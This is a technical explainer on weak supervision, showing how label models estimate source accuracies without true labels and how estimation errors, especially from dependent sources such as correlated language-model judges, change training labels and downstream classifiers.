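# Label models and classifier training in weak supervision: when errors in estimated source accuracies reduce downstream performance

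## From labelling functions to a trained classifier

Weak supervision is a family of methods for training a classifier without hand-labelled data. Hand labels are slow to collect and, where only an expert can supply them, expensive. Practitioners instead gather several cheap, fallible sources of labels, such as keyword rules, database lookups, existing models or crowd workers. Each source votes for a class on the examples it applies to. A statistical model called the *label model* estimates how often each source is right and merges the votes into one training label per example. The classifier that goes into use, called the *end model*, is then trained to predict those labels from the examples themselves.

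The label model has no true labels to check its estimates of source accuracies against, so some of them will be wrong. A wrong estimate may change none of the training labels or flip thousands of them, and the end model may or may not reproduce the resulting mistakes. Judging how much an error matters therefore requires a fairly exact account of how the label model turns votes into labels and how the classifier learns from them.

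### Sources and their votes

A *source*, or labelling function, is any function that takes an example and returns either a class or an *abstention*. The introductory tutorial for Snorkel, an open-source weak-supervision system that began at Stanford University, builds a spam filter for YouTube comments out of ten such functions. One labels a comment as spam if the text contains "http" and abstains otherwise. Another labels any comment of fewer than five words as legitimate, because short comments tend to be remarks like "cool video!". Each of these two functions can assign only one class, but other sources can assign either. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes one that helps decide whether a sentence asserts that a certain chemical causes a certain disease. The function looks for the word "causes" between the two names. It returns "true" if the chemical comes first and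 "false" if the disease comes first, and it abstains if the word is missing.

Practitioners don't expect such rules to be right every time or to apply to much of the data. In the tutorial, the "http" rule votes on 11.9% of the training comments and the short-comment rule on 22.6%. The broadest of the ten rules votes on 35.7%. It votes that a comment is legitimate when an off-the-shelf sentiment tool gives the comment a high subjectivity score.

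Running every source on every example gives a matrix of votes with a row for each example and a column for each source. *Coverage* is the share of examples on which at least one source votes (for a single source, the share on which it votes). *Overlap* is the share with at least two votes, and *conflict* the share with votes for different classes. The documentation for Snorkel computes all three on a matrix small enough to check by eye, with classes 0 and 1 and a dash here for an abstention:

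| Example | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 4 | – | 0 | – |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the five rows contain a vote, so coverage is 0.8. Rows 1, 3 and 5 contain at least two votes, so overlap is 0.6. Only row 3 contains a disagreement, so conflict is 0.2.

Real matrices can be much emptier. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016), which gave the method its present form, reports a news application in which 40 sources together covered 29.4% of the examples, overlapped on 1.4% and conflicted on 0.15%. On a genomics task with 146 sources, coverage was 53.6%, overlap 26.7% and conflict only 2.1%. Conflict matters most because, where only one source votes or all the voters agree, any merging rule that treats the sources as better than chance will pick the class they voted for, and the estimated accuracies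 affect only how confident the label is.

### From votes to a label

The simplest merging rule is *majority vote*, which counts every non-abstaining source equally. It has no parameters to misestimate, but it gives a source that is right 95% of the time the same weight as one that is right 55% of the time.

The simplest label model repairs this with one number per source. Suppose there are two classes, + and −, and that they are equally common. Source $i$ votes with some probability $b_i$ whatever the true class is, and when it votes it is right with probability $a_i$, its *source accuracy*. Suppose also that the sources vote independently given the true class: once the class is fixed, learning that one source erred gives no information about whether another did. This is the basic model of Ratner and colleagues in 2016. Write $\lambda_i$ for the vote of source $i$, equal to +1, −1 or, for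 an abstention, 0. The joint probability of all the votes and a class $y$ is then

$$P(\lambda, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\prod_i P(\lambda_i \mid y),$$

where the factor for source $i$ is $b_i a_i$ if it voted for $y$, $b_i(1-a_i)$ if it voted against $y$, and $1-b_i$ if it abstained.

To turn this into a label, divide the value for $y=+$ by the value for $y=-$. The two halves cancel. So do the factors of the abstaining sources, since $1-b_i$ is the same for either class, and so does $b_i$ for the sources that voted. What remains is a factor $a_i/(1-a_i)$ for each source that voted + and the inverse of that for each source that voted −. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

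$$\log\frac{P(+\mid\lambda)}{P(-\mid\lambda)} = \sum_i \lambda_i w_i, \qquad w_i = \log\frac{a_i}{1-a_i}.$$

The *soft label* is the probability of +, which is $1/(1+e^{-S})$, where $S$ is the sum. The *hard label* is only the more probable class, given by the sign of $S$. If the classes are not equally common, $S$ also includes a constant, the log-odds of the class frequencies.

This label model is therefore a weighted vote. A source's weight is zero at an accuracy of 0.5, 0.41 at 0.6, 2.20 at 0.9 and 4.60 at 0.99, and it grows without limit as the accuracy approaches 1. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so a vote for + counts as evidence for −. The formula changes little with more than two classes. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, use the same one-accuracy model to combine answers from several language models. They assume a source's errors are spread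 evenly over the $m$ wrong candidates and get the weight $\log(a_i m/(1-a_i))$, which is zero at an accuracy of $1/(m+1)$ instead of one half.

No other rule does better under these assumptions, a result that Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit to Nitzan and Paroush in 1982. For each pattern of votes, a rule must answer + or −, and the chance that its answer is right is the posterior probability of the class it picks. The best rule therefore picks the more probable class for every pattern, and the sign of the weighted sum gives that class. The theorem requires the true accuracies, but a label model has only estimates. The estimates are not needed if all the sources are equally accurate and better than chance, because the weights are then equal and majority vote is optimal. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses this point to justify plain voting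 among repeated answers from a single language model.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Two rules that search for nearly the same phrase will make mistakes on the same examples, and the formula counts their shared evidence twice.

### A worked example

Take three sources with accuracies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and an example on which they vote +, − and −. Majority vote returns −, two to one. The label model multiplies the odds:

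$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6} = 9\times\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{2}{3} = 4.$$

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 0.8, so the soft label is 0.8 for + and the hard label is +. The weighted votes sum to 2.20 − 0.41 − 0.41 ≈ 1.39, which is log 4.

It is worth seeing what the same three sources do over a whole dataset. If all three vote on every example, the votes can fall in only three ways, up to swapping the classes:

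| How the votes fall | Share of examples | Odds for the first source's class | Soft label for that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 34% | 20.25 | 0.95 |
| One weaker source disagrees | 48% | 9 | 0.90 |
| Both weaker sources disagree | 18% | 4 | 0.80 |

The two weaker sources have a combined weight of 0.81, less than half that of the first, so they never overturn it. The hard labels are therefore the first source's votes, which are right 90% of the time. Majority vote differs from them only in the last row, where it is right one time in five, and this lowers its overall accuracy to 79.2%, well below that of the best source. The weaker sources change only the label model's confidence, by separating examples on which the first source is 95% likely to be right from those on which it is 80% likely.

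### Training on soft labels

A hard label discards that confidence. Ratner and colleagues illustrate the cost with an accurate source that votes rarely and a poor source that votes often. Someone who takes the first source's label where there is one, fills in the rest from the second, and trains on the mixture as if all its labels were equally good has a training set with an expected accuracy of 60.3%, hardly better than the poor source alone. Their remedy is to pass the soft labels on to the end model through a *noise-aware loss*. This is the ordinary training loss averaged over the classes, with the soft label as the weights. If $p_j$ is the soft label for + on example $x_j$, $h$ is the end model and $\ell$ is its usual loss, the end model minimises

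$$\sum_j \big[\,p_j\,\ell(h(x_j),+) + (1-p_j)\,\ell(h(x_j),-)\,\big].$$

In the worked example, let $q$ be the probability that the end model assigns to +, and let the loss be the usual log loss. The example then contributes

$$-0.8\log q - 0.2\log(1-q).$$

If the end model gives both classes equal probability ($q=0.5$), the loss is 0.693. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.500 at $q=0.8$, then rises as $q$ increases further, to 0.929 at $q=0.99$. Training on the hard label + would replace the expression with $-\log q$, which keeps falling as $q$ approaches 1. Training on the majority vote would replace it with $-\log(1-q)$, which keeps falling as $q$ approaches 0.

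Many classifiers, including logistic regression, compute a score, the log-odds $\log(q/(1-q))$, and convert it to a probability $q$. The noise-aware loss for this example is smallest when the score equals log 4, which is the label model's sum of weights. Each example considered alone therefore gives the end model a target score of $S$, and an error in one source's weight shifts the target by the same amount wherever that source votes. The end model cannot fit each target separately because all the examples share its parameters, so errors can cancel.

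Some training libraries do not accept soft labels. The spam tutorial uses one of these libraries to train its classifier, so it rounds each soft label to the more probable class and warns that this step loses information.

### Why train an end model at all

The label model can classify examples itself only when the sources' votes are available. When every source abstains, the sum is empty and the soft label is just the frequency of the class. The end model takes the example's features as input, such as the words of a sentence or the pixels of an image, so it can label any example.

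In Ratner and colleagues' chemical–disease task, all 33 sources abstain on the pair magnesium and myasthenia gravis in the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration." A neural network trained on the soft labels of other sentences classifies the pair correctly. They explain that sentences that trigger a rule also contain words that no rule mentions. The network learns to associate those words with the labels too, and can use them to classify a sentence where no rule fires. With more unlabelled text, it can learn more of these associations.

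The spam tutorial measures the difference, though on what it calls a toy dataset. On the test comments, majority vote over the ten rules is 84.0% accurate and the label model is 86.0% accurate. A logistic regression on words and short phrases, trained on the label model's output, reaches 94.4%. Part of that gap comes from comments on which no rule votes. The tutorial treats these as ties, which it breaks at random when scoring majority vote and the label model. It drops such comments from the classifier's training data because they carry no signal and tend to hurt performance.

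Another reason to train a classifier is that a source may be a database that is unavailable when the classifier runs, or a model too large to call each time. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) use large language models and reward models (models trained to score answers) to judge whether a proposed answer to a question is correct, and combine the verdicts using the independent-source posterior derived above. They then train a 400-million-parameter model on the combined scores. It keeps 98.7% of the full collection's accuracy and cuts computation by up to 99.97%.

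### From patient records to labelling functions

The statistical core of the pipeline is much older than the pipeline itself. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) studied the mistakes different observers make in compiling a patient's record. They showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from the recorded responses alone, when the true answers are unknown. Their model gives each observer a separate rate for each kind of confusion between classes. A model with a single accuracy per source is a restricted version of it. Crowdsourcing researchers later used such models to combine the answers of paid online workers.

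Ratner and colleagues applied the idea to programs in 2016, under the name *data programming*, and noted that with independent sources their model is equivalent to the crowdsourcing one. A crowdsourcing project has many workers who each label a little, whereas data programming has a fixed set of functions that each label a large part of the data, so its accuracy estimates improve with more unlabelled examples rather than more annotators. Dawid and Skene wanted the error rates and true responses themselves, while data programming uses the merged labels to train a classifier with the noise-aware loss.

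Before that, the same researchers and their collaborators had combined rules with a hand-written script that tried them in a fixed order and took the first label returned. Tuning such a script often took weeks. On three text-extraction tasks, replacing it with a label model raised the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 2.34 points on average. Because the baseline was the script and not majority vote, this gain cannot be attributed specifically to accuracy weighting.

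Many of the sources are now language models, but the steps are largely the same. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) look for mistakes in the reference answers of benchmarks that test how well models translate questions into database queries. They compare each reference answer with queries written by several language models, derive votes of "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain" from the comparison, and merge the votes with a label model. They then keep an equal number of the most confident cases from each class and train further models on the hard labels. Rozza and colleagues, by contrast, stop at the weighted vote and train no end model. Other methods, which *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) calls joint models, train the label model and the end model together as one network. In the two-stage form, unlike in joint models, one can locate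 a mistake by the label model and trace its effect on the end model.

### The three links

The label model first estimates each source's accuracy $a_i$ from the pattern of agreement among the sources. This estimate can be off because there is too little data or because the model's assumptions, especially independence between sources, are false. The gap between the model's estimates and the true parameters is the *label-model error*.

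Estimated accuracies affect a training label only through the weights of the sources that voted on that example. An error in these estimates can shift the soft label slightly, or it can change the sign of the weighted sum of votes and flip the hard label. It has no effect on examples where no source voted.

The third link is the trained classifier, or end model. It fits many examples at once, so wrong labels scattered among similar examples may largely cancel. But if the wrong labels follow a feature, for example if every comment with a web link is mislabelled, the end model can learn that pattern. Label accuracy is therefore an uncertain guide to classifier accuracy. In the spam tutorial, the label model beat majority vote by two points, but the tutorial doesn't train a classifier on the majority-vote labels, so we can't tell from its classifier's 94.4% accuracy how much of that gain remained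 after training.

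## Estimating source accuracies without true labels

The label model has to estimate each source's accuracy from how often the sources agree. Two sources that guess at random agree half the time. If two sources make their mistakes independently and agree much more often than that, both must be well above chance (or both well below it). With at least three sources, these agreement rates determine each source's accuracy, as long as the independence assumption holds.

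### From agreement rates to accuracies

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, turn this idea into a closed formula, the *triplet method*, which they built into a system called FlyingSquid. Take two classes, +1 and −1, and sources that vote on every example. Let $y$ be the true class. The product $\lambda_i y$ is 1 when source $i$ is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is

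$$r_i = E[\lambda_i y] = 2a_i - 1,$$

where $a_i$ is the source accuracy as before. Call $r_i$ the source's *edge*. It is 0 for a source at chance, 0.6 for one that is right 80% of the time, and 1 for a perfect one.

Now multiply the votes of two sources. Because $y^2=1$, the product $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ equals $(\lambda_1 y)(\lambda_2 y)$. If one source's being right is independent of the other's being right, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

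$$E[\lambda_1\lambda_2] = r_1 r_2.$$

The left side needs no labels, since it is the share of examples on which the two sources agree minus the share on which they disagree. A third source adds two more equations, for $r_1r_3$ and $r_2r_3$. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third cancels everything except $r_1$:

$$|r_1| = \sqrt{\frac{E[\lambda_1\lambda_2]\,E[\lambda_1\lambda_3]}{E[\lambda_2\lambda_3]}}.$$

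The sources with accuracies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 from the earlier worked example have edges of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The first agrees with each of the others on 58% of examples, and the two weak ones agree with each other on 52%. The three products are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, and the formula gives $\sqrt{0.16\times0.16/0.04}=0.8$ for the first source, which matches its true edge.

The formula gives the size of each edge but not its sign. Reversing the sign of all three edges leaves every product unchanged, so three sources that are better than chance produce the same agreement rates as three that are worse than chance by the same amount. Practitioners choose the sign by assuming that the sources are better than chance on average.

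Nor does the formula work with only two sources, since a single product cannot determine two edges. The problem is the same if each source has a separate error rate for each class and the class frequencies are unknown. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, count five unknowns for two such sources and only three observable quantities. Three sources are enough here too. Code the votes as 0 and 1, let $\theta$ be the frequency of the positive class, and let $J_i$ be the source's accuracy on positives plus its accuracy on negatives, minus 1. Independence then implies

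$$\mathrm{Cov}(\lambda_i,\lambda_j) = \theta(1-\theta)J_iJ_j, \qquad T = \theta(1-\theta)(1-2\theta)J_1J_2J_3,$$

where $T$ is the average product of all three votes after subtracting each source's mean. Dividing $T^2$ by the product of the three covariances cancels every $J$ and leaves $(1-2\theta)^2/(\theta(1-\theta))$. That ratio fixes $\theta$ up to a swap of the classes, and the sign of $T$ settles the swap if every $J_i$ is positive. The covariances then give each $J_i$, and the share of positive votes from each source separates its two accuracies.

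### Likelihood and matrix completion

Maximum likelihood, the approach of Dawid and Skene, uses the whole pattern of votes instead of pairs. It chooses the parameters that make the observed patterns most probable, where the probability of a pattern is the earlier joint probability of votes and class, summed over the classes. The usual algorithm, expectation–maximisation (EM), alternates between two steps. The first computes a soft label for every example from the current parameters. The second treats those soft labels as true and recounts how often each source votes for each class. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out both steps for language models used as annotators. EM improves the likelihood at each round but can stop at a local maximum, and *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that a finite run need not reach the global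 maximum.

A system called MeTaL, which Ratner, Hancock and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision*, works from the covariance matrix of the votes. Imagine adding the true label to that matrix as one more variable and inverting it. In the inverse, the entry for two sources is zero if they are independent given the label and the other sources. Nobody can compute this larger inverse, but its block for the sources differs from the inverse of the observed matrix only by a term $zz^T$, where the vector $z$ depends on the unknown accuracies. Every entry that should be zero therefore gives an equation,

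$$z_i z_j = -(\Sigma^{-1})_{ij},$$

with $\Sigma$ the observed covariance matrix. These equations have the same form as the triplet products. MeTaL finds the $z$ that fits them best and converts it into accuracies.

MeTaL's advantage over a plain independence model is that the user can declare two sources dependent, and MeTaL then drops the equation for that pair. But the user has to know which pairs are dependent or estimate them by another method. Enough equations also have to remain to determine the accuracies. If two of three sources are dependent, only two equations remain for three unknowns, so there is no unique solution. Adding a fourth source that is independent of the rest solves the problem. MeTaL warns users when the structure they declared leaves the accuracies undetermined. In simulations by Ratner, Hancock and colleagues with many dependent pairs, MeTaL recovered the accuracies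 when given the right structure, while a model that assumed independence failed.

### Error from limited data

Even where the assumptions hold, agreement rates counted on a finite sample are slightly off, and the triplet formula can magnify the error when its denominator is small. In the example with edges of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, the estimate for the strong source divides by the product for the two weak ones, which is only 0.04. On 10,000 examples, that product has a standard error of about 0.01. If it is two standard errors too high, at 0.06, and the other two products are exact, the strong source's estimated accuracy is 0.83 instead of 0.9. If it is two standard errors too low, at 0.02, the estimate is 1.07, which is impossible. If all three sources were 80% accurate, the same two-standard-error range would give estimates between 0.79 and 0.81. The weak sources in this example make the strong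 source's accuracy hard to estimate, even though they barely affect the merged labels.

Fu and colleagues prove a general bound. For $m$ conditionally independent sources and $n$ unlabelled examples, the expected error in the label model's parameters is at most

$$\frac{3.19\,C}{r_{\min}^5}\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $r_{\min}$ is a lower bound on the size of the sources' edges. Quadrupling the data halves the bound. Lowering the worst source's edge from 0.6 to 0.2 multiplies it by 243. This is a worst-case guarantee, so actual errors may be much smaller, but Fu and colleagues also show that no estimator can improve on the $\sqrt{m/n}$ rate across all such models when the sources never abstain. The bound for MeTaL falls at the same $1/\sqrt n$ rate and likewise worsens as the weakest source approaches chance. It also worsens as users declare more dependencies, because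 fewer equations remain.

Each source belongs to many triplets, and FlyingSquid takes the mean or median of the resulting accuracy estimates. When Fu and colleagues instead used one randomly chosen triplet per source, the label model's performance fell by 23.8 points on average.

Abstentions shrink the sample further, because two sources can be compared only where both vote. In Ratner and colleagues' news application, which had 1.4% overlap, a million documents would provide at most 14,000 useful comparisons for any one pair. Replacing abstentions with random votes does not solve this problem. When Fu and colleagues tried it, performance fell by 25.6 points.

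### Error that more data cannot remove

Suppose now that three sources are each right 80% of the time, so that every edge is 0.6, but the first two share some of their errors. Under independence the product for this pair would average 0.36. Let it be 0.6 instead. The third source is independent of both, so the other two products are still 0.36. A label model that assumes independence computes

$$r_1 = r_2 = \sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.36}{0.36}} \approx 0.775, \qquad r_3=\sqrt{\frac{0.36\times0.36}{0.6}}\approx 0.465.$$

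These edges correspond to accuracies of 0.887 for each source in the pair and 0.732 for the third source. The extra agreement between the first two raises the label model's estimates of their accuracies and lowers its estimate for the third, which does not share that agreement.

The effect on the soft labels depends on how the sources vote. Both sources in the pair are right on 70% of examples and both are wrong on 10%, so their agreement on a class multiplies its odds by 7. When they vote + and the third source votes −, the true posterior odds for + are $7\times\tfrac14=1.75$, a probability of 0.636. The following table compares the true posterior with the results of the independence formula, using first the true accuracies and then the estimated ones.

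| How the votes fall | Share of examples | Class of the hard label | True posterior | Formula with true accuracies | Formula with estimated accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 58% | Unanimous choice | 0.966 | 0.985 | 0.994 |
| The pair against the third | 22% | The pair's choice | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.958 |
| The pair disagrees | 20% | The third's choice | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.732 |

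All three calculations give each pattern the same hard label, and 86% of those labels are right. The errors are in the confidence, mostly in the middle row, where it should be 64% but is 96%. Training with the noise-aware loss would fit the end model to these labels as if they were nearly certain, although more than a third of them are wrong.

The two dependent sources should get less weight because of their dependence. The correct weights are 0.97 for each of them and 1.39 for the third source, but the estimated weights are 2.06 and 1.01. The estimation step therefore raises the pair's weights when it should lower them.

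More examples of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because three independent sources with accuracies of 0.887, 0.887 and 0.732 would produce the vote patterns in the table in exactly the same proportions. Maximum likelihood under the independence assumption therefore gives the same wrong accuracies as the triplet method, and so does matrix completion if the user has declared no dependencies. With more than three sources, different triplets start to give conflicting accuracy estimates, which contain some information about where the dependence lies.

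### Splitting the label model's loss into its causes

Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, work out how much this kind of mistake costs. They consider $m$ sources with $d$ dependent pairs that the label model does not know about, each source depending on at most one other. They measure the label model by its expected log loss on the true label, and show that the loss is exactly

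$$\underbrace{H(y\mid\lambda)}_{\text{irreducible}} \;-\; \underbrace{E\big[D(P(\lambda)\,\|\,\hat P(\lambda))\big]}_{\text{sampling noise}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{\text{dependent pairs}} I(\lambda_i;\lambda_j\mid y)}_{\text{inference bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i E\big[D(P_i\,\|\,\tilde P_i)\big]}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains about the true class even for someone who knows the exact distribution of votes and labels. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the true frequencies of vote patterns and those in the sample. It shrinks to zero as the sample grows. The third is the information that two dependent sources share beyond what the true class explains. The label model incurs this error even with perfect accuracies, because it multiplies the sources' probabilities as though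 they were independent. The fourth measures how far each source's estimated vote probabilities $\tilde P_i$ are from the true ones $P_i$.

For the three-source example with unlimited data, the four terms are 0.331, 0, 0.060 and 0.076. Shared errors raise the loss from 0.331 to about 0.47. Slightly more than half of this increase comes from wrong accuracies, and the rest would remain even if the label model used the true accuracies.

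When Chen and colleagues estimate the accuracies from labelled examples, the fourth term shrinks to zero as the sample grows. When they use unlabelled examples and randomly chosen triplets, part of the term remains however large the sample. For $m$ sources with $d$ dependent pairs, they bound this bias by a term of order $d/m$ multiplied by the strength of the strongest dependence. The ratio arises because a random triplet contains a dependent pair with probability $6d/(m(m-1))$, and the loss adds up the resulting errors over all $m$ sources. With ten sources in five dependent pairs, a third of all triplets contain a dependent pair and so give wrong accuracy estimates.

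The persistent bias also changes how many unlabelled examples are needed to match one labelled example. Chen and colleagues find that this number is constant if the independence assumption holds. If the assumption fails, the number grows in proportion to the amount of unlabelled data, because past some point additional unlabelled examples barely improve the estimates.

Their remedy is to compute every triplet estimate for a source and take the median. With ten sources in five dependent pairs, each source belongs to 36 triplets. Eight of these include its partner and four include another dependent pair. The other 24 give the right answer with enough data, and since these are the majority, so does the median. Their proof shows that this works for more than five sources if $d$ is less than $(m-1)(m-2)/4$, given enough unlabelled data to tell the dependent pairs from the rest. The median cannot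 help with three sources, where there is only one triplet, and it does not correct the inference bias.

Real sources are less tidy than this. Chen and colleagues tested the correction on 50,000 IMDb film reviews, with simple rules that vote for a positive or negative review when certain words appear. They used 40,000 reviews to estimate the accuracies and the rest to score the merged labels, without training an end model:

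| How the accuracies were estimated | F1 of the merged labels |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled reviews, ordinary triplets | 64.81 |
| Unlabelled reviews, median correction | 68.12 |
| Labelled reviews | 71.79 |

The correction recovers a little under half of the gap. Chen and colleagues had expected it to recover only part, because the theory allows only a few dependencies and they anticipated many small ones among such rules. Accuracies estimated from 120 labelled reviews gave an F1 of 68.92, higher than the corrected estimate from 40,000 unlabelled reviews. Combining the two kinds of estimate raised F1 to 69.64.

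### Language models as dependent sources

Much of the recent work on dependent sources concerns language models used as *judges*, which vote on questions such as which of two answers is better. Their errors overlap a great deal. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey sampling, $k$ sources with average error correlation $\rho$ are worth about

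$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, which here comes to 2.2. On the items where all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Using models from different companies does not solve this. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different families. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.56 among three recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, even though their mean accuracy was 92%. Pairs that combined a frontier model with a small open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07. Combining models of different capability thus seems to reduce error correlation more than combining models from different companies, but it means including weaker judges.

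If the three-source example is a guide, a label model that assumes independence should overrate whichever judges share the most errors. Kohli compared Dawid and Skene's model with majority vote on four tasks. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, did so on six others, with panels of 11 to 20 smaller models, and added a method of their own that allows for shared influences. The figures are percentages of merged labels that are correct:

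| Study | Task | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | MNLI | 72.0 | 70.7 | – |
| | SNLI | 77.7 | 77.6 | – |
| | AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 89.5 | – |
| | RewardBench | 92.7 | 92.7 | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | PKU-Better | 70.1 | 55.1 | 77.9 |
| | PKU-Safer | 69.8 | 54.8 | 73.1 |
| | SHP | 62.6 | 61.2 | 69.5 |
| | CivilComments | 69.1 | 73.5 | 74.9 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 54.6 | 56.4 |
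| | Summarize | 60.0 | 70.5 | 81.4 |

On these tasks, estimating accuracies under the independence assumption can gain up to 10.5 points over majority vote or lose up to 15. Knowing the true accuracies would not have helped Kohli's panel much, because the panel lacked independent evidence and reweighting cannot supply it. When he weighted each judge by its accuracy against the human labels, the accuracy of the merged labels on MNLI rose only from 72.0% to 72.2%. The judges' accuracies there were all between 64% and 72%, so the correct weights were nearly equal.

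CARE starts from the same matrix as MeTaL but allows for several hidden variables instead of one. One is the true quality of an answer, and the others are influences that affect many judges at once, such as the answer's length. The method splits the inverse covariance matrix into one part for direct dependencies between judges and another for the hidden variables. The tensor version then divides the judges into three groups that look independent given the hidden variables, and solves for all of them from three-way products, much as the triplet method does with single sources.

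We cannot tell from the votes alone which hidden variable is the truth. Zhao and colleagues assume it is the strongest source of shared variation, because they expect quality to affect more judges than any other influence. If length affected more judges than quality did, the method would label answers by length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when it is unclear whether quality is the strongest influence.

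Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, instead add a term for each pair of judges to the label model. If these terms are the same for both classes, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights adjusted for the dependence, like the correct weights of 0.97 and 1.39 above. If the terms differ by class, whether the judges agree is also evidence about the class. The theoretical result concerns judges that are each better than chance but tend to vote together when the true class is positive, usually but not always correctly. A rule that assumes independence, even when given each judge's true error rates, still mislabels a fixed share of the positive examples however many judges there are, because it treats many judges making the same error together as overwhelming evidence for the wrong class. The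 error of a rule that accounts for the dependence approaches zero as judges are added.

Balasubramanian and colleagues used six judges and estimated the parameters without labels. They report 90% accuracy on a relevance task for the model with class-specific terms, compared with 82% for the independence-based weighted vote and 80% for majority vote. In the same order, the accuracies were 79%, 72% and 69% on toxicity, and 68%, 61% and 60% on judging summaries.

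The evidence that modelling dependence between sources helps is encouraging, but it comes mainly from the developers of such models, and a test of simpler corrections was less favourable. Hossain and colleagues tried two rules for choosing which majority labels to trust. One discounts agreement among judges with correlated errors, and the other counts only support from outside a suspect group. Neither beat plain majority vote on any of eight factuality datasets. On 319 preference questions that the majority of their ten judges got wrong, leaving out one cluster of correlated judges would have corrected 104, but finding the right cluster required the true labels.

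Ameur and colleagues find a similar limit in theory. They show how to turn a bound on the strength of the dependence into a range of possible answers, but the bound has to come from outside the votes, for example from a sample that people have checked. In one of their simulations, three judges' scores of an AI agent's work are used to estimate how often the agent succeeds. As the judges' errors became more dependent, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.0085 to 0.0343. When the estimate also used human labels for a random 10% of the cases, its average error stayed below 0.01 throughout.

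## When a wrong accuracy estimate changes the training labels

Many errors in the estimated accuracies leave the winner of the weighted vote unchanged. For the earlier three sources, with accuracies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the correct soft label is 0.8 when the first votes + and the other two vote −. If the label model estimates the first source's accuracy at 0.75, that source multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 9, and the soft label falls to 0.57. The hard label stays + unless the estimate drops below 9/13, or about 0.692, where the first source's odds of being right equal the combined odds of the other two, $1.5\times1.5=2.25$.

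The next table extends this to the whole dataset, with the other two estimates kept correct. The middle columns give the soft label for the class the first source votes for.

| Estimate for the first source | All three agree (34% of examples) | One weaker source disagrees (48%) | Both weaker sources disagree (18%) | Correct hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 90% |
| 0.90 (true) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 90% |
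| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 90% |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 79.2% |

Every estimate above 0.692 gives the same hard labels. Just below 0.692, the label model becomes identical to majority vote, so the two weaker sources can outvote the strongest one, and accuracy drops by 10.8 points to 79.2%. It stays there until the estimate reaches 0.5. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, prove that, in general, the accuracy of the weighted vote changes in steps as one estimate varies, and that the highest step contains the true value.

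They suggest, from a numerical example with four sources, that overestimating a source's accuracy tends to do more harm than underestimating it. In the three-source example, this is true only of the weak sources; for the strong source, underestimation is the harmful error. Underestimating a weak source's accuracy, even at 0.5, changes no hard label. But if the label model estimates one weak source's accuracy above 0.857, the two weak sources can together outvote the strong one. Above 0.931, the label model follows the overestimated source everywhere and is right only 60% of the time.

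### Near-ties

If $S$ is the correct weighted sum of votes on an example, errors in the voting sources' weights can flip the hard label only if together they change the sum by at least $|S|$. Soft labels change whenever the errors don't cancel exactly. For example, if every weight is too large by the same factor, the hard labels stay the same but the soft labels are overconfident.

Small errors therefore flip only labels that were almost as likely to be wrong as right, so these flips reduce accuracy only slightly. If the accuracies are instead 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the two weaker sources together outweigh the first, 1.69 to 1.39. A label model that estimates the first source's accuracy at 0.85 instead of 0.8 reverses the label on the 17% of examples where the weaker pair opposes that source. The pair is right on only 58% of those examples, so overall accuracy falls by just 2.6 points.

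The effect of an error on a source's weight depends on the source's accuracy. Underestimating the accuracy by one percentage point lowers the weight by 0.04 near an accuracy of 0.5, by 0.11 at 0.9 and by 0.70 at 0.99. Overestimating the accuracy of a 99% accurate source by one point makes its weight infinite. Berend and Kontorovich replace the log-odds with the estimated accuracy minus one half when a source's accuracy is known only from a few checked answers. This weight is always finite, but the resulting rule cannot make full use of a single very accurate source.

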